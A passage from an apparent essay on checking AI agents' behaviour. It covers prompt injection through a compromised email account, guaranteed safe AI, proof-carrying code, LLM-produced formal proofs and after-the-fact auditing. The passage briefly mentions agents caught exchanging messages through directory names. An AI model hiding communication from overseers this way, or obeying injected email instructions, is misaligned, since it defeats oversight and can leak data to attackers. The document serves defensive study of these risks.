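A vague request can't supply that specification. Suppose the user says "Do what Bob's email asks." Bob might have asked the agent to send the budget to a new outside accountant, or an attacker who has taken over Bob's account might have asked for it to go to a different outside address. The user's request is the same in both cases, so a policy based only on that request must either allow both emails, which could leak the budget to the attacker, or block both, which prevents the agent from doing the legitimate task.

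A more precise policy needs trusted information from somewhere else, such as a list of approved accountants. The agent could also ask the user what they meant, but Ma and colleagues cite research by Sehwag and others which found that agents become much more susceptible to injection when they try to clarify an ambiguous request. It would be safer for ordinary software to show the user the exact recipient and file and ask for approval.

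### A world model, a specification and a verifier

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed a much more ambitious kind of checking called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect the world. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in that world. If M is the world model, A the AI system and φ the specification, the proof has to show that

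every course of events that M allows when A acts satisfies φ.

A weaker version would prove that the probability of violating φ stays below a stated limit.

For the email agent with only a send function, the world model could be a short description of how a mail server delivers messages, and the specification could be that only the manager's address receives messages. That would be easy to prove, but guaranteeing that the summary won't mislead the manager would be far harder, because the world model would have to include the true state of Project X and how the manager will interpret the text.

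The main objection to the program is that a proof about a model guarantees nothing about the world if the model is wrong. Bensalem and colleagues discuss this problem in robotics. Shielding, an established method, corrects unsafe actions but requires knowledge of how the environment behaves, which developers of language-model agents don't have. Other methods give weaker guarantees when their assumptions about the environment stop holding during a run. Specifications have a similar problem, because nobody designing an agent can list every way it could fail.

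In the discussion of the forum post *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a supporter of provably safe AI answers the halting problem objection by noting that developers can design systems to be verifiable. Designing them this way still doesn't provide an accurate model of the world.

The program's clearest progress has been in software, where the "world" can be a processor instead of a workplace. The newsletter *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) covered new benchmarks for verified code, including CLEVER, on which every method tested struggled to produce fully verified programs from descriptions of small functions. Claude has since completed nearly all of the CLEVER problems that don't contain contradictions. The newsletter also reported the launch of Theorem, a company that soon helped produce proofs on a much larger scale.

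### Programs that come with proofs

George Necula and Peter Lee developed proof-carrying code in the 1990s to let a computer safely run programs from strangers. It moves the hard part of verification from the person who runs a program to the person who supplies it:

1. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy.
2. The supplier writes a program and a proof that the program obeys the policy.
3. The owner's software works out from the program and the policy what the proof has to establish, then checks each step of the proof.
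4. The program runs only if the proof is valid.

Suppose the policy is that every email must go to the manager, and an agent supplies this program:

```python
for r in recipients:
    if r == manager:
        send(r, summary)
```

At the line that sends the email, the checker knows that r equals the manager's address, because the program has just tested it. It therefore needs a proof of

r = manager ⇒ r = manager,

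which is trivially true. Without the test in the second line, the checker would know nothing about r and would need a proof that every possible r equals the manager's address. That is false, so no valid proof exists and the program never runs.

Finding a proof can be very difficult, but checking a finished one is mechanical, so the owner doesn't have to trust whoever wrote it. This suits language models, which can be good at finding proofs but sometimes make things up. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, so the model has to try again. The checker is a small program, like the monitor that Anderson wanted to be small enough to analyze completely.

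For decades, most software projects did not use formal verification because proofs were so hard to write. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. Its 8,700 lines of code required 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 for each line of code.

Language models have greatly reduced that work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

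Anthropic and Theorem started from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on large numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. They turned 239 of these tests into statements about every input smaller than 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all. For each test program, Claude wrote a proof that the program always exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Rocq, a proof checker, then verified the proofs. Claude also fixed bugs it found along the way.

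The proofs cover single-threaded programs with a fixed amount of memory, in a model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor. They don't rule out other bugs in the libraries. The comparison with seL4 also overstates the improvement, because the seL4 team proved that their kernel does what its specification requires, a much stronger guarantee than never crashing.

Google DeepMind has verified part of Signal, a widely used messaging system. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, report that AI agents wrote over three million lines of proof to verify Signal's core cryptographic protections down to individual machine instructions. *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts the total at about 6.5 million lines and explains that the proof covers a small test program for one-to-one messaging, not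 Signal's whole software library.

### What cheap proofs leave undone

In these projects, people already knew what they wanted to prove. Almost any program should avoid crashing, and cryptographers had studied what a secure messaging protocol should guarantee. Existing software can also serve as a specification. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool that translates code from one proof language to another and automatically generates the statement a correct translation must satisfy. Using the original as the specification works well for rewriting a program, but any mistake in the original then counts as correct behavior.

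An agent's task often has no existing version to copy the rules from. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes writing specifications and choosing the right models and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but errors in verified software support it.

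Symbolic Software (2026), a critic of the verification company Cryspen, found a mistake in the formal specification of one of Cryspen's cryptographic libraries. The specification had described a decompression step incorrectly since its first version in August 2024. Trying to prove that the code matched the specification would have exposed the mistake, but the developers had told the proof checker to accept that part without proof. The project's status page still listed it as verified.

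The software that a proof relies on can also have bugs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes 105 million test runs of a program with proofs in Lean, another proof language. The tests found no memory errors in the program's own code, which is strong evidence that the proofs worked. But they found two bugs in code that the proofs didn't cover, including one in the software that runs Lean programs. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* warns that users of a verified library must still trust the verification tools, the compilers and any unverified code the library depends on.

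Anthropic and Theorem avoided having to trust a compiler by proving properties of the finished machine code. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, considers this an improvement but notes that people still have to trust the models of the processor and of Linux. Claude wrote about a billion lines of proof for the project. People don't have to read the proofs, but they still have to read the definitions and decide whether those describe the right thing.

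Writing those definitions can be a large project. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, point out that Python, a language agents often use, has no precise written definition. In practice, Python is whatever its main implementation, CPython, does. They had AI agents copy CPython's functions into Lean and test each copy against the original. So far, 4,071 functions have passed review, covering 16 percent of CPython. The work produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that let ordinary Python code crash the program or corrupt its memory. Writing proofs exposed these faults because the writer has to state what happens in every unusual case. Since the copies only record what Python does, someone still has to decide which behavior is a mistake.

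Rules are hardest to write down for the parts of software that people interact with directly. Keles compares a database to a car's engine, which has a well-defined job, and a user interface to the seat, for which no formula exists. An email agent has both kinds of requirement. "Only the manager receives this message" can be an exact rule, but "the summary gives a fair impression of the project" probably can't.

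### Settling the standard after seeing the case

An auditor also needs a standard of good behavior, but can often apply it after learning the facts. In traffic law, for example, drivers know in advance exactly what a speed limit requires, but a court can decide after the fact whether someone drove carelessly, considering the weather, the road and what the driver could see.

Suppose the manager is on leave and the agent sends the Project X summary to the deputy. A rule written in advance would block the email unless its author had thought of this case. An auditor could see the manager's automatic reply and accept the agent's decision. The auditor could also object to the mention of a colleague's illness, even if no rule covered medical information.

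Auditors can use unwritten standards in software too. Logic bugs violate an implicit rule about how a program should work, but they rarely cause the crashes that automatic tools look for. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to find these bugs, and the simplest worked best. A model can therefore search for violations even when nobody has written a complete specification.

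Such findings are also easier to confirm than a general guarantee. Keles notes that a test is a claim about one case, while a proof is a claim about all cases. A person can check a bug report by following its steps, but a single mistake in the definitions can invalidate a proof's conclusion. An auditor who finds the colleague's illness in the summary can show the user the sentence. But finding no such sentence in a thousand summaries doesn't guarantee that the next one will be acceptable.

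Waiting to set the standard has drawbacks. Two auditors may judge the same email differently, and knowing the outcome can make a reasonable decision look careless to them. Developers also need some standard in advance to train an agent to behave well. A crude rule that can stop a leak may be better than a careful review afterward, even if the rule sometimes blocks a legitimate email.

Developers can turn an auditor's decisions into rules for later cases. For example, after investigators found agents exchanging messages through directory names, a developer could restrict who may create directories on a shared service. An auditor who accepts the email to the deputy could add a rule that lets a deputy receive summaries while the manager is on leave. That rule would need a trusted record of who is on leave and who is covering for them, or an attacker could get the summary by sending a fake automatic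 reply.
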